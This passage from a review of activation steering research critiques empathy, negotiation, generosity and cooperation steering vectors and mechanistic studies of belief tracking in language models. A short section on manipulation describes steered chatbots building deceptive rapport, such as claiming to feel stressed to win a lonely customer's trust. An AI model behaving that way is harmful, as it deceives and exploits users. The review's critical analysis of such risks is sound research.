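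A fairer test would tune the strength separately for each method and change one thing at a time. Steering layer 2 at every position would isolate the effect of the 15-token span, and steering a different layer at the same 15 positions would isolate the effect of the layer.

### More polite bargaining, similar deals

For negotiation, the steered Llama played a buyer and an instructed Mistral-7B played the seller, starting from real Craigslist conversations in which the seller had already lowered the price. The first six rows give the percentage of the buyer's first replies with each feature. A positive price change means that the buyer paid less than in the original conversation:

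| Single-turn negotiation | Unsteered | Instruction in the prompt | Steering everywhere | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 15 | 38 | 41 | 44 |
| Hedges | 22 | 33 | 31 | 41 |
| Apologies | 8 | 18 | 20 | 31 |
| Indirect requests | 11 | 24 | 33 | 37 |
| Directness | 48 | 30 | 22 | 19 |
| Dismissiveness | 23 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Agreement rate (%) | 3.50 | 4.08 | 4.05 | 4.20 |
| Price change (%) | −0.31 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

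The paper's clearest evidence that steering had an effect is that STAR made large changes to style compared with the unsteered model, all six of them significant. This is less surprising because the examples used to build the vector include "Would you be open to...", which is an indirect request. A simple instruction also produced much of the change. STAR differed significantly from the prompted model only in apologies, indirect requests and directness, and from steering everywhere only in hedges and apologies.

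The agreement rate hardly changed. STAR's price was significantly better than the unsteered model's, but the difference was 0.83 percentage points, or 83 cents on a $100 item. STAR did not significantly beat the prompted model. It is unclear what "final price" means in the roughly 96% of conversations that ended without an agreement.

When choosing a strength of 2.5 for negotiation, Chebrolu and colleagues recorded an agreement rate of 78% on 100 tuning conversations, but the rate in the test was about 4%, and they don't explain the gap. They also state that the single-turn test used 5,155 conversations. With that many in each condition, the six-point difference in gratitude between STAR and the prompted model would be highly significant, but the reported p-value of 0.163 implies a few hundred per condition.

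In longer negotiations, where the buyer replied twice, steering both replies again changed the style. Gratitude rose from 18% with neither reply steered to 51% with both steered, and indirect requests rose from 12% to 45%. The agreement rate rose from 4.80% to 6.64% and the price improvement from 0.25% to 0.71%, but neither difference was significant. Annotators also rated 200 negotiation replies, but Chebrolu and colleagues report only how well the annotators agreed, not their scores.

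### The gain in longer conversations

Chebrolu and colleagues tested their vectors in longer emotional conversations, in which Mistral played a friend with a problem and Llama replied twice. The share of positive replies was about 0.78 whether they steered both replies or neither. They nevertheless cite a rise from a baseline of 0.33 to about 0.78 as evidence that the vectors transfer to new dialogues.

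The low "baseline" therefore can't be the ordinary unsteered model, although one figure caption calls it unsteered. The 0.33 almost certainly belongs to the prompted model. The appendix lists unsteered generation and prompting with an instruction as separate comparisons, and the ratings of longer conversations compare the four steering patterns with a "Prompt Baseline".

For disclosure, the 2025 version reports no significant difference between steered and unsteered conversations in sentiment, gratitude, apologies, hedges or any other listed category. The chi-squared statistic for sentiment, which grows with the size of a difference, was 1.25 between steered and unsteered conversations and 463.80 between steered conversations and the baseline. Steering therefore accounts for essentially none of the rise in positive sentiment. Gratitude rose from 0.19 to between 0.64 and 0.68 with or without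 steering, so the vector accounts for at most about 0.04 of the increase.

The prompted model's low score may not be a fault. The sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews, so it could easily mark "That sounds really tough" as negative. Annotators gave the prompted conversations an average of 3.21, slightly above the 3.08 for unsteered ones, although they rated only ten prompted replies.

The other averages were 3.44 when both replies were steered, 3.37 when only the first was, and 3.16 when only the second was. None of the differences between the five conditions was significant, with every adjusted p-value at least 0.97.

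Chebrolu and colleagues nevertheless propose that steering has "representational momentum", meaning that its effects persist and grow after the steering stops. Their first piece of evidence is that the increase in gratitude was about 20 times larger in longer conversations than in single replies. That increase also occurred without steering, so it can't show that steering's effects grew. Their other evidence is that conversations with only the first reply steered had the highest naturalness score, 3.88, compared with 3.41 when both replies were steered, but this difference wasn't significant either. Some persistence would be unsurprising, because a warm first reply stays in the text that the model reads before writing the second.

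### Direction without appropriateness

Chebrolu and colleagues identified three kinds of failure among the replies that annotators scored poorly. In the first, the model repeated itself. When a friend asked it not to brush off a question, it sent its previous message again word for word: "But I am ok. I'm just tired out." In the second, it invented context, responding to news about beach plans with a story about men who had been drinking all day. In the third, it was far too warm. When someone in a chat about who was going sledding mentioned "My roommates", the steered model expressed great happiness and added, "You have grown up into such an amazing person."

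The paper doesn't report how often each failure occurred or whether the unsteered model made the same mistakes. The unsteered model may well have repeated itself and invented context too, since annotators gave its replies lower average scores for content and fit. Excessive warmth is the failure most likely to come from the vector.

Chebrolu and colleagues explain all three by saying that a fixed vector encodes a direction but not when that direction is appropriate. Suppose, for example, that a message about a bereavement calls for a warmth of 4 and a question about bus times calls for 1, while the unsteered model gives 2 and 1. Adding 2 to both gives 4 and 3, which suits the bereavement but is too warm for the bus times. Adding 1 gives 3 and 2, which is wrong for both. No fixed addition works because the first reply needs a correction of 2 and the second needs none.

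They suggest building vectors from examples that match the state of the conversation, or adjusting the steering strength as the conversation develops. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. Its method decides when to steer separately from how to steer, and steers strongly only when it detects undesired behaviour, such as toxic text. Doing the same for empathy would be harder, because the detector would have to recognise when someone wants comfort and how much, which is much of the social skill the vector was supposed to add.

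### Manipulation

Chebrolu and colleagues warn that the same technique could steer models towards manipulation, emotional exploitation or "deceptive rapport-building at scale". They recommend auditing how steered models behave and constraining their use, but they don't develop either safeguard. Their own disclosure vector carries this risk, since its positive example begins, "To be honest, I've been feeling quite stressed". A chatbot that told this to a lonely customer would be winning trust with a false claim about its life.

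STAR provides little evidence about how well such manipulation would work. All the tests used existing conversations and simulated partners, so no real person responded to a steered message. The buyer steered to be more polite got its simulated seller to agree barely more often than the unsteered buyer did.

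## Generosity and cooperation vectors in economic games

Economic games make it easier to see whether steering changes what a model does as well as how it talks, because each move is an amount of money or a single word. Most of the steering experiments below use one of these three:

- Dictator Game: One player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cared only about money would give nothing.
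- Trust Game: The first player sends some of the $100, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to send back.
- Prisoner's Dilemma: Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a common version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting always pays the individual more, although mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection.

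Economic games score a model's choices, so nobody has to judge whether a reply shows empathy, and kind wording can't raise the score. Researchers also know what a purely selfish player would do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the Dictator Game as a pure measure of prosociality because the recipient can't retaliate. But the paper also links giving to the discomfort of breaking a norm of equal shares, so a $50 gift may come from following that norm.

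*Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (Ma, 2025) steered Dictator Game decisions with vectors for changes such as "male" to "female". Three studies from 2026 targeted generosity and cooperation directly.

### A generosity vector from a one-word contrast

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two Dictator Game prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". They averaged the valid amounts among the model's ten most likely next tokens, weighted by probability. The model gave 49.1% of the money with "generous" and 22.1% with "selfish". With neither word it gave 46.4%, compared with about 28% for people. Most of the difference between the two prompts therefore came from the word "selfish".

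They could have subtracted one activation from the other to get an ordinary contrastive vector. Instead, they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Each feature has a fixed direction and a level of activity that depends on the text. The team scored every feature by how far the generous-selfish difference points along its direction:

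score = (generous activation − selfish activation) · feature direction

They repeated this for nine pairs of prompts with different sums and synonyms, such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept the top 2,048 features, or 0.024% of the dictionary, from those that scored highly with the same sign in all nine pairs. These features were most common around layer 20 of 32.

Activation patching then showed that some of the features affect the answer. The team classified 328 as "System 2" features, which were relatively more active on multi-step reasoning problems, and 327 as "System 1" features, which were relatively more active on quick judgements about sentiment or stereotypes. Replacing the System 2 values in the generous run with those from the selfish run cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the System 1 values cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing those of a random set of the remaining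 features cut it by 0.6. Zhang and colleagues caution that the labels are based on when features are active and aren't evidence that the model deliberates as people do.

They built the steering vector from both groups by multiplying each feature's change in activity by its direction and adding up the results at each layer. Although the features cluster around layer 20, the team added these vectors at every layer except the first and last. The additions accumulate, as in STAR's steer-everywhere comparison, so even at a strength of 1 the total shift may be larger than the one the word "generous" produces.

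### Transfer to other games

In the Trust Game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% at a steering strength of 1, and 2.8% at −1. The same vector shifted contributions to a shared pot and gifts that the experimenter multiplied by 4 or by 0.25. Answers to three reasoning puzzles barely changed, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the vector doesn't simply alter numerical answers.

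The puzzles are a weak control. Positive steering pushed Dictator Game gifts towards an equal split, and negative steering pushed them towards zero. A vector that only made "50" more likely and "0" less likely could produce both shifts without affecting the puzzles, whose correct answers are 1, 5 and 7.

The team found that features associated with strategy changed allocations much more than features associated with sentiment. They identified strategy features by the words each feature promotes, counting "0" as a sign of self-interest and "50" as a sign of fairness, so some of these features may simply promote the answer itself. Promoting "50" can't explain the results of the shared-pot game, where players had only $20 to contribute, but a general push towards "half" could.

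A better control would allow any answer from 0 to 100 without affecting anyone else. Zhang and colleagues ran two such tasks, one dividing $100 between a safe and a risky asset and the other dividing it between today and next year. They plot the results but don't discuss how far the answers moved. The risky-asset task also matters for the Trust Game, because sending money to someone who may keep it is a gamble.

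In the Ultimatum Game, it is unclear which responses count as generous. One player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. Positive steering raised the minimum offer the model would accept. This fits a preference for equal shares, but a responder who wanted the other player to have money would accept lower offers. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, trained a probe for the responder's role in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and labelled accepting an offer as "high altruism". A steered model that demanded more would seem less altruistic by their measure and more generous or fair by Zhang's. Acceptance is a poor sign of altruism, though, because a purely selfish responder would also accept any offer above zero.

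### The cooperative override

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves for 50 rounds. "Nash play" means mutual defection, the one outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only their own move. When asked for a one-word answer, three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct cooperated in about 2% of rounds.

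The researchers examined the 8B model with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. "Defect" was more probable than "cooperate" through layer 23. The probability of "cooperate" then rose to 95% at layer 30, but the last layer lowered it to 39%. In the 70B Llama, it also rose late, to 97%, but ended at 82%. The researchers call this rise a "cooperative override" and conclude that the last layer's correction determines whether a model defects.

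Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's main causal evidence comes from a single direction in the residual stream. They didn't find a circuit, which usually means an identified set of components and the connections between them. Switching off the five attention heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the probability of cooperating by only 0.041, compared with 0.220 for switching off every head in layer 10.

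They computed this direction from a difference of means at layer 22, scaled it to length 1, and added it at every token position in layers 20, 22 and 24. They also tried clamping, which sets the amount of the direction to a chosen value. These are the results for a few prompts, with the start of the text that followed:

| Intervention | Strength or value | Probability of cooperating | Text that followed |
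|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | −20 | 0.042 | One non-Latin token, repeated |
| Adding | −5 | 0.005 | "My response: (to be filled" |
| None | – | 0.376 | "Please respond with your answer. I" |
| Adding | +10 | 0.818 | "BUT BE HUB CO" |
| Adding | +40 | 0.953 | One non-Latin token, repeated |
| Clamping | −30 | 0.000 | "My (r)response: (" |
| Clamping | +30 | 0.926 | "Please make a decision, and we" |

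Over the full set of 50 prompts, cooperation averaged 0.393 without steering and 0.821 at +10. The effect stopped growing before the strongest settings. Cooperation peaked at 0.974 at +15, and steering at −20 reduced it slightly less than steering at −5 did.

These probabilities compare only the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". If the model gives "Cooperate" a probability of 0.095% and "Defect" 0.005%, the score is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.005) = 0.95, even though the model would write one of the two words only once in a thousand tries. The 0.953 at +40 therefore doesn't mean the model would cooperate 95% of the time, and the text shows that it had stopped answering. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say their steering results concern this comparison, not freely generated text, and they report no games played by a steered model.

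### Adding compared with clamping

Adding shifts every activation by the same amount. Clamping first measures how much of the direction is already there, and then makes up the difference:

h' = h + (c − h·v)·v

Here v has length 1, h·v is the amount of v in the activation, and c is the chosen value. If the amount is 2 for one text and 4 for another, adding 3 gives 5 and 7, while clamping to 5 gives 5 for both. Clamping therefore erases any information this direction carried about the text, such as whether the opponent had cooperated so far.

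Clamping probably kept the text more fluent because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied it only at the final position in layer 22, which left the model's activations for the rules and the history of play intact. When they added the vector at every position in three layers, they distorted the whole context that the model uses to write its next word. Adding the vector only at the final position would show whether clamping itself makes any difference. The fluency check also covered only eight tokens for each of two prompts.

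Across twenty clamp values from −30 to +30, the probability of cooperating rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this the causal core of their study, but their own control tests weaken this evidence. When they recomputed the direction from three new samples of prompts, the new directions were nearly identical to each other but almost perpendicular to the original. Clamping them to +30 gave probabilities of only 0.08 to 0.51, so the usual method didn't recover the direction that worked.

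Surprisingly, two of the three random directions had most of the original direction's effect between the extreme clamps. Changing the clamp from −30 to +30 moved the probability from 0.858 to 0.038 for one and from 0.786 to 0.111 for the other. These changes go the opposite way from the original's, but this doesn't matter because the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. The results suggest that large clamps can substantially change the result of this comparison without targeting anything about cooperation.

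### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

Changing the names of the moves mattered more than changing the payoffs. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos rescaled the payoffs, the three larger models still cooperated at least 89% of the time. When they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%, and the late rise inside the 8B model disappeared. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the original labels trigger the override.

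The vector might then only make one word more likely than another. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue against this using the Stag Hunt, which has no "Defect" option. Two hunters get 4 points each if both hunt a stag, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 regardless, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. The same vector also shifted the model's choice in this game, but towards the hare, the choice that doesn't rely on the other player. So the vector affects more than the word "Defect", but it isn't a general direction for cooperation.

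### Stated reasons, predictions and moves

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B for altruism, forgiveness, and the expectation that others will be altruistic or forgiving. For altruism, they used 50 moral dilemmas with instructions to favour either self-sacrifice or self-interest. They averaged the activations over each response and computed contrastive vectors, which they added at layer 20 of 28. GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered replies and extracted the moves.

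Altruism steering changed both the model's stated reasons and its choices. In the Dictator Game, the average gift rose from $15 to $55 at a steering strength of 3. At that strength, the word "kind" appeared about once per reply, up from almost never. At −3, "utility" appeared 1.5 times per reply, up from 0.2. The reasons and choices didn't always change in proportion. In a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss, raising the strength to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the payment by only half.

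Steering toward forgiveness sometimes moved the model's explanations and choices in opposite directions. The explanations were rated more forgiving in all the games, so a judge that read only them would have reported success in every game. Yet in Trust Games with a partner who had previously kept everything, the steered model sent less money. It talked about "rebuilding confidence" and recommended sending a cautious amount of around $30, whereas the unsteered model more often sympathised with the partner and stressed the possible gains. Choices also became less forgiving in a game about paying to punish someone and in one about choosing a partner.

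Sun and Zhang asked the model to predict what the other player would do. The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness did. They conclude that the model's representations of "I am altruistic" and "others are altruistic" are partly separate. This is plausible, but the expectation vectors came from instructions about predicting other people, which gave them an advantage on this test. Sun and Zhang don't report whether steering the model to expect generosity also makes it send more money.

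Negative altruism steering had weak effects, and at strengths beyond −2 it increased offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness and altruism may lie along different directions. Starting points may also partly explain why negative steering had less effect, because a model that gives $15 can lower its offer by only $15 but raise it by $85. Zhang's Llama model also rose more than it fell in the Trust Game, where it started at 16.4%, rose by 26.8 points and fell by 13.6. A low starting point can't explain why strong negative steering raised offers, but replies also became less coherent at high strengths, which may account for some of that increase.

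### Changed preference or changed reasoning

Steering might make a model give more by changing its preferences over outcomes or by changing its inferences about the other player. The Dictator Game can't provide evidence of changed inferences, because the recipient does nothing that the giver has to predict. The larger gifts in both studies therefore show at most a changed preference, and possibly only a changed tendency to answer "50".

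In the Trust Game, expectations matter. If a player sends s dollars and expects to get back a share r of the tripled amount, the expected payoff is:

100 − s + 3·r·s = 100 + (3r − 1)·s

A selfish player who doesn't mind risk should send everything if r is above one third and nothing if it is below. Raising r from 0.30 to 0.40 would increase this player's transfer from $0 to $100 without making the player more generous.

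Economists developed a way to separate these motives in people. Cox (2000) compared the Trust Game with versions that remove one motive at a time. In one version, which the economics teaching site EconPort calls a dictator control, the second player can't return anything, so only concern for that player can explain the transfer. The difference between the two transfers measures trust in being repaid. Suppose steering raises the Trust Game transfer from $20 to $45. If the control transfer rises from $15 to $40, the gap stays at $5 and steering has changed the model's preferences. If the control transfer stays at $15, steering has raised the return the model predicts or its tolerance for risk.

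Zhang and colleagues came close to this design by testing Dictator Games with multipliers of 2 and 4, but they didn't use 3 or make the comparison. Their unsteered model gave away 46.4% when it could get nothing back, but only 16.4% when the amount it sent would be tripled and the other player might return some. Subtracting the first figure from the second would give a negative amount of trust, so the model may respond more to the wording of the two games than to their payoffs.

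Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, had the same people play both games and also measured their expectations and attitudes to risk. Researchers could do the same with steered models, but the expectation a model states may not be the one that determines its move. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked unsteered models how various people would play the Trust Game and then had the models play as those people. The models' predictions were often inconsistent with the transfers they made.

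Varying the evidence about the other player would avoid that problem. If steering improved a model's social reasoning, the model should send more to a partner who has always returned half and less to one who has always kept everything. A model that had only become more generous would send more to both. BigToM's paired stories use the same logic.

If the change is one of preference, researchers still need to find out which preference. *IDEEA* (2026), another steering study, distinguishes four in the Dictator Game: maximising one's own payoff, one's lead over the other player, equality, or the total. Dividing a fixed $100 can't separate all of these, because selfish and competitive players both give nothing and the total never changes. Choosing among four fixed outcomes can:

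| Model gets | Other player gets | Best choice for a player who wants |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | $60 | The most for itself |
| $55 | $10 | The largest lead |
| $50 | $50 | Equality |
| $60 | $90 | The largest total |

The size of a shift in dollars can also mislead. In a standard model of inequality aversion, a player who is ahead values an outcome as:

value = own payoff − b × (own payoff − other's payoff)

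Giving away a dollar costs the player $1 and narrows the gap between the two payoffs by $2. A player dividing $100 therefore gives nothing if b, the weight placed on that gap, is below 0.5, and gives half if it is above. Steering that moved b from 0.45 to 0.55 would raise the gift from $0 to $50, even though the underlying preference had hardly changed. Palmer and colleagues (2025) estimated parameters of this kind for language models in a Federal Reserve paper. Most models favoured equal splits, apparently more strongly than people do, and steering with control vectors moved them towards maximising their own payoff.

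Neither explanation is convincing if the effect depends on how researchers present the game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying the payoffs can change how often models cooperate, even though the best moves stay the same. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models given 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas as payoffs with no story defected about 91% of the time. Adding payoffs to a realistic story also made play more self-interested. A steering effect that survived new labels, rescaled payoffs and a different story would be much better evidence of a changed preference than an effect seen under only one prompt.

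Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, point out that cooperation may come from concern for the other player, hope of a return favour, or a mistaken view of the opponent. They estimate a language model's preferences together with habits such as looking only one round ahead or repeating the last move. Equations fitted to one game helped predict play in others, while preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did so inconsistently. They varied the models' behaviour with prompts, but researchers could fit the same equations before and after steering to see whether it changes a model's preferences or only how it chooses.

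## What a belief direction represents: beliefs, photographs and Python variables

The belief direction that Zhu and colleagues used on Mistral may represent outdated information in general rather than beliefs in particular. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines this possibility in other models by comparing beliefs with photographs and copied variables in a computer program, which can also go out of date.

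Psychologists have long used photographs as a control in studies of false belief. If a parked truck moves, a photograph of it becomes outdated, and so does the belief of someone who left before it moved, but only the belief is a mental state. In people, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which many researchers take as evidence that the brain has mechanisms specialised for thinking about minds.

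### Three kinds of outdated record

In one of the stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, but Alice would still look for it on Elm Avenue. In the true-belief version, she sees Bob move it. In the photograph version, a photographer replaces Alice and takes a picture before or after the move, and the question is where the picture shows the truck.

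In the Python version, the program defines b with either "b = a.copy()" or "b = a", then changes one element of the list a. The model has to give the value at the same position in b. After "b = a.copy()", b is a separate list and keeps the old value. After "b = a", b is another name for the same list, so its value changes too. The copy corresponds to Alice missing the move.

Sahin and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers of 40 attention heads. They used activation patching, copying the output of one head at a time, only at the last token, from one prompt into a matched prompt. Suppose Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper in one story but sees a move from Juniper to Elm in the other, so that "Elm" is correct in both. If a head carries only whether Alice's belief is outdated, copying its output from the second story into the first should push the answer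 to "Juniper", which is wrong for both. To find the heads that carry the answer itself, they kept the belief outdated (or current) in both stories and changed the location.

The heads that registered a mismatch with the current world were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads were in both groups for belief questions. When the two stories differed in both respects, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the separate tests, with a correlation of 0.98. Gemma-2-27B showed the same division.

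Largely the same attention heads mattered in all three domains. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects of changing the mismatch correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code. If the model had only memorised Sally-Anne stories, there would be no reason to expect the same heads to matter for Python.

### Steering belief answers with photographs and code

Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 of the mismatch heads, in layers 28 to 36. For each head, they computed contrastive directions from outdated and up-to-date prompts, separately for beliefs, photographs and code, and scaled them to the same length before adding them.

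On belief questions, the photograph directions moved the answer by 23.2 logits more than random directions did. The belief directions moved it by 20.9 and the code directions by 15.6. A shift of 23.2 logits multiplies the odds between two answers by about 12 billion. When the researchers shuffled the directions among the 22 heads, the effect was at most 1 logit, so each head needed its own direction.

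Transfer to the other two domains was weaker. This table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the domain's own directions:

| Questions about | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python variables | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The first row is strong evidence of a shared mechanism, because directions computed from text about photographs can't contain anything specific to Alice's mind. The other rows show that the directions aren't interchangeable. This may be partly because the team chose the 22 heads using belief questions, and other heads may matter more for code.

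The researchers chose the sign of the push separately for each prompt so that it always favoured the wrong answer. They pushed towards the new location if Alice had missed the move and towards the old one if she had seen it. An ordinary steering vector pushes every prompt the same way, so this experiment doesn't show how to improve a model. The measure also compares only the two locations, so it doesn't show how often the model would have written either of them.

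"Separate record" may describe the signal better than "outdated". In the stories, the outdated answer is always the location mentioned first, so Sahin and colleagues used Python programs to test these two properties separately. The heads' effects remained when the answer was at the same position in both programs. In another test, the heads' outputs reflected whether b was a separate copy from the changed list, even when the element in question was the same in both. If beliefs work the same way, the heads would respond to Alice having missed an event even when the question is about something the event didn't change.

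### Redirecting attention at layers 42 to 46

Sahin and colleagues also tested how the mismatch signal leads to an answer. They computed a contrastive vector after layer 41, with false-belief prompts as the examples and true-belief prompts as the counterexamples. They scaled this vector to four times its natural size and added or subtracted it at the last token, just before 26 answer-fetching heads in layers 42 to 46.

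On false-belief prompts, before steering, these heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. Subtracting the vector made them attend more to the current location than to the old one. On true-belief prompts, adding the vector moved attention from the current location to the old one. The vector therefore changed where the heads retrieved information from.

The answers changed much less than the attention did. On false-belief prompts, accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, although the heads now favoured the wrong location. On true-belief prompts, it fell from 92.9% to 64.4%. Restoring the heads' original queries, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens a head draws on, undid 21% of the shift in preference on false-belief prompts and 58% on true-belief ones. Redirected attention therefore explains part of the shift, but the signal must also reach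 the answer by other routes.

### How a lookback works

The fetching step resembles the lookback, a mechanism that Prakash and colleagues had described in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The story comes before the question, so the model can't prepare for everything it might be asked. A lookback works like a cloakroom, where the attendant puts one copy of a number on the coat, gives the owner another, and later matches the two to find the coat. In the model, one copy of a label sits beside the stored information and another reaches the place where the model will use that information. An attention head then matches the two labels and copies the information to that place.

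In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. Llama-3-70B-Instruct labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its type. It answers a question about Carla and the cup in two steps:

1. The labels for "second character" and "second object" at the end of the question match those stored with the coffee. This retrieves the label "second drink".
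2. "Second drink" matches the label on the word "coffee", and the model retrieves the word itself.

The best evidence for these labels comes from an activation patching experiment. In a second story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is the first drink, tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the last token from this story into the original one. At layers 34 to 52, the patch changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the activation must have carried "first drink" rather than "tea". From layer 56 on, the same patch gave "tea", so by then the model had retrieved the word.

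If the story adds that Carla can see Bob, a third lookback brings in what Carla could learn from watching him. The link between the added sentence and the later question forms around layers 24 to 31. The researchers could not determine exactly what information the lookback retrieves.

Prakash and colleagues' stories mostly test ignorance rather than false belief. Nobody swaps the drinks, and a character who didn't see a container being filled should have no belief about its contents, so the right answer is "unknown". They report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM, where characters hold false beliefs.

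### A slot for the value and a selector at the question

Suppose a text says that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. A model should answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup itself. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where models separate the belief from the reality. They trained sets of eight directions so that copying only the part of an activation along these directions from one text to another would change the answer.

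The researchers found what they call a value slot at the token that carries the colour. Directions trained on questions about Anna's belief changed answers about reality almost as well as directions trained on reality questions did, and vice versa, with 95% of the effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. If the slot stored "blue, according to Anna", directions trained on her belief should have left answers about reality unchanged.

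The selector, which Steele and colleagues call a router, is at the last token of the question. To find it, they copied part of an activation from a separate text about someone's belief, with a different object and colour, such as a green bowl. The answer about Anna's cup changed from "red" to "blue" every time. A copied colour would have changed it to "green", so the copied part carried an instruction to use the believed value. A matching part from a text about reality changed "blue" to "red".

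The belief and reality selectors are largely separate. Using one in place of the other recovered at most 28% of the effect. The model also normally uses both selectors. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief selector from OLMo-2, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, and removing the reality selector lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

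A linear probe at the colour's token could tell believed colours from real ones with 100% accuracy, but changing the slot at that token changed the model's answers about both. Someone who steers where a belief probe is most accurate could therefore change the model's answers about the real world as well as its answers about beliefs.

Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model has to infer. In one item, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Changing which painter Carol sees changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. When the text stated a belief, extra information about who saw what made no difference. Both kinds of belief used much the same slot.

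### How the accounts fit together

The three studies describe different parts of the process. Lookbacks explain how a model finds the right character, object and value in a text. The mismatch signal and the selector concern which of two competing values the model should use. Steele and colleagues think a lookback fills the slot when the model must infer a belief. Sahin and colleagues propose that the mismatch signal determines whether the model retrieves the old or the current value, and that a lookback then finds the exact word.

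The mismatch signal and the selector may be different, because the two teams compared different prompts. Sahin and colleagues always asked about Alice and varied whether she had missed the move. Steele and colleagues kept the text the same and varied whether the question was about Anna or the cup. To answer "Elm Avenue", a model has to identify Alice as the subject of the question and detect that her information is out of date. A steering vector computed from false-belief stories could strengthen either step, and the usual scores wouldn't show which.

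Neither team has shown that its signal is the label used in a lookback. Steele and colleagues changed the residual stream and didn't test the matching inside attention heads. Sahin and colleagues used only two locations per story, so their signal could be a true pointer or just a bias towards the older location. Stories with three or more possible locations would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

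It is also unclear whether the mechanisms exist in the models that steering is supposed to help. Prakash and colleagues chose models that could already do the task. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 95% right when the characters couldn't see each other and 92% when the story specified who could see whom. The base version of Llama-2-13B, one of the models that Bortoletto and colleagues steered, got 33% and 12%. In such a model, steering might strengthen a weak version of the same mechanism, or it might work differently.

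### Consequences for steering

A vector that improves false-belief answers could be acting on how the model tracks old and current values in general. Such a vector could still be useful, and photographs or code might be good sources of examples for building one. But if the vector is always on, the model may also give old values when someone asks about the present.

Sahin and colleagues measured this damage by adding their false-belief vector while the model answered 225 simple questions about where something is, with no beliefs involved. The average probability of the correct word fell from 0.90 to 0.63. True-belief accuracy fell to 64.4% with the same vector. It also fell to 78.2%, about half as far, with a vector of the same length computed after shuffling the true-belief and false-belief labels. Some of the harm therefore comes from making any large change at this point in the model.

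The position of the intervention also matters. In the slot-and-selector account, a push towards "belief" at the last token of the question would separate the two kinds of answer, while changing the slot would change both. Intervening at the question can still disrupt some answers, as Steele and colleagues found when they copied the belief selector into Qwen prompts that already asked about a belief. They suspect that the separate texts they copied from put the model in a slightly unusual state.

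Simple contrastive vectors may also fail to capture the selector. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tried to switch Qwen2.5-3B from reporting an object's real colour to reporting its colour in a painting. The difference of means changed the answer in 48% of cases, while twenty random directions of the same length changed it in 16% to 58%. A single trained direction succeeded in 88% of cases in a related test where the random control reached 58%, and four trained directions succeeded every time. Sahin and colleagues beat their controls with mean-difference vectors, but they used a larger model, steered at other layers, and got their best results from separate directions for each head.

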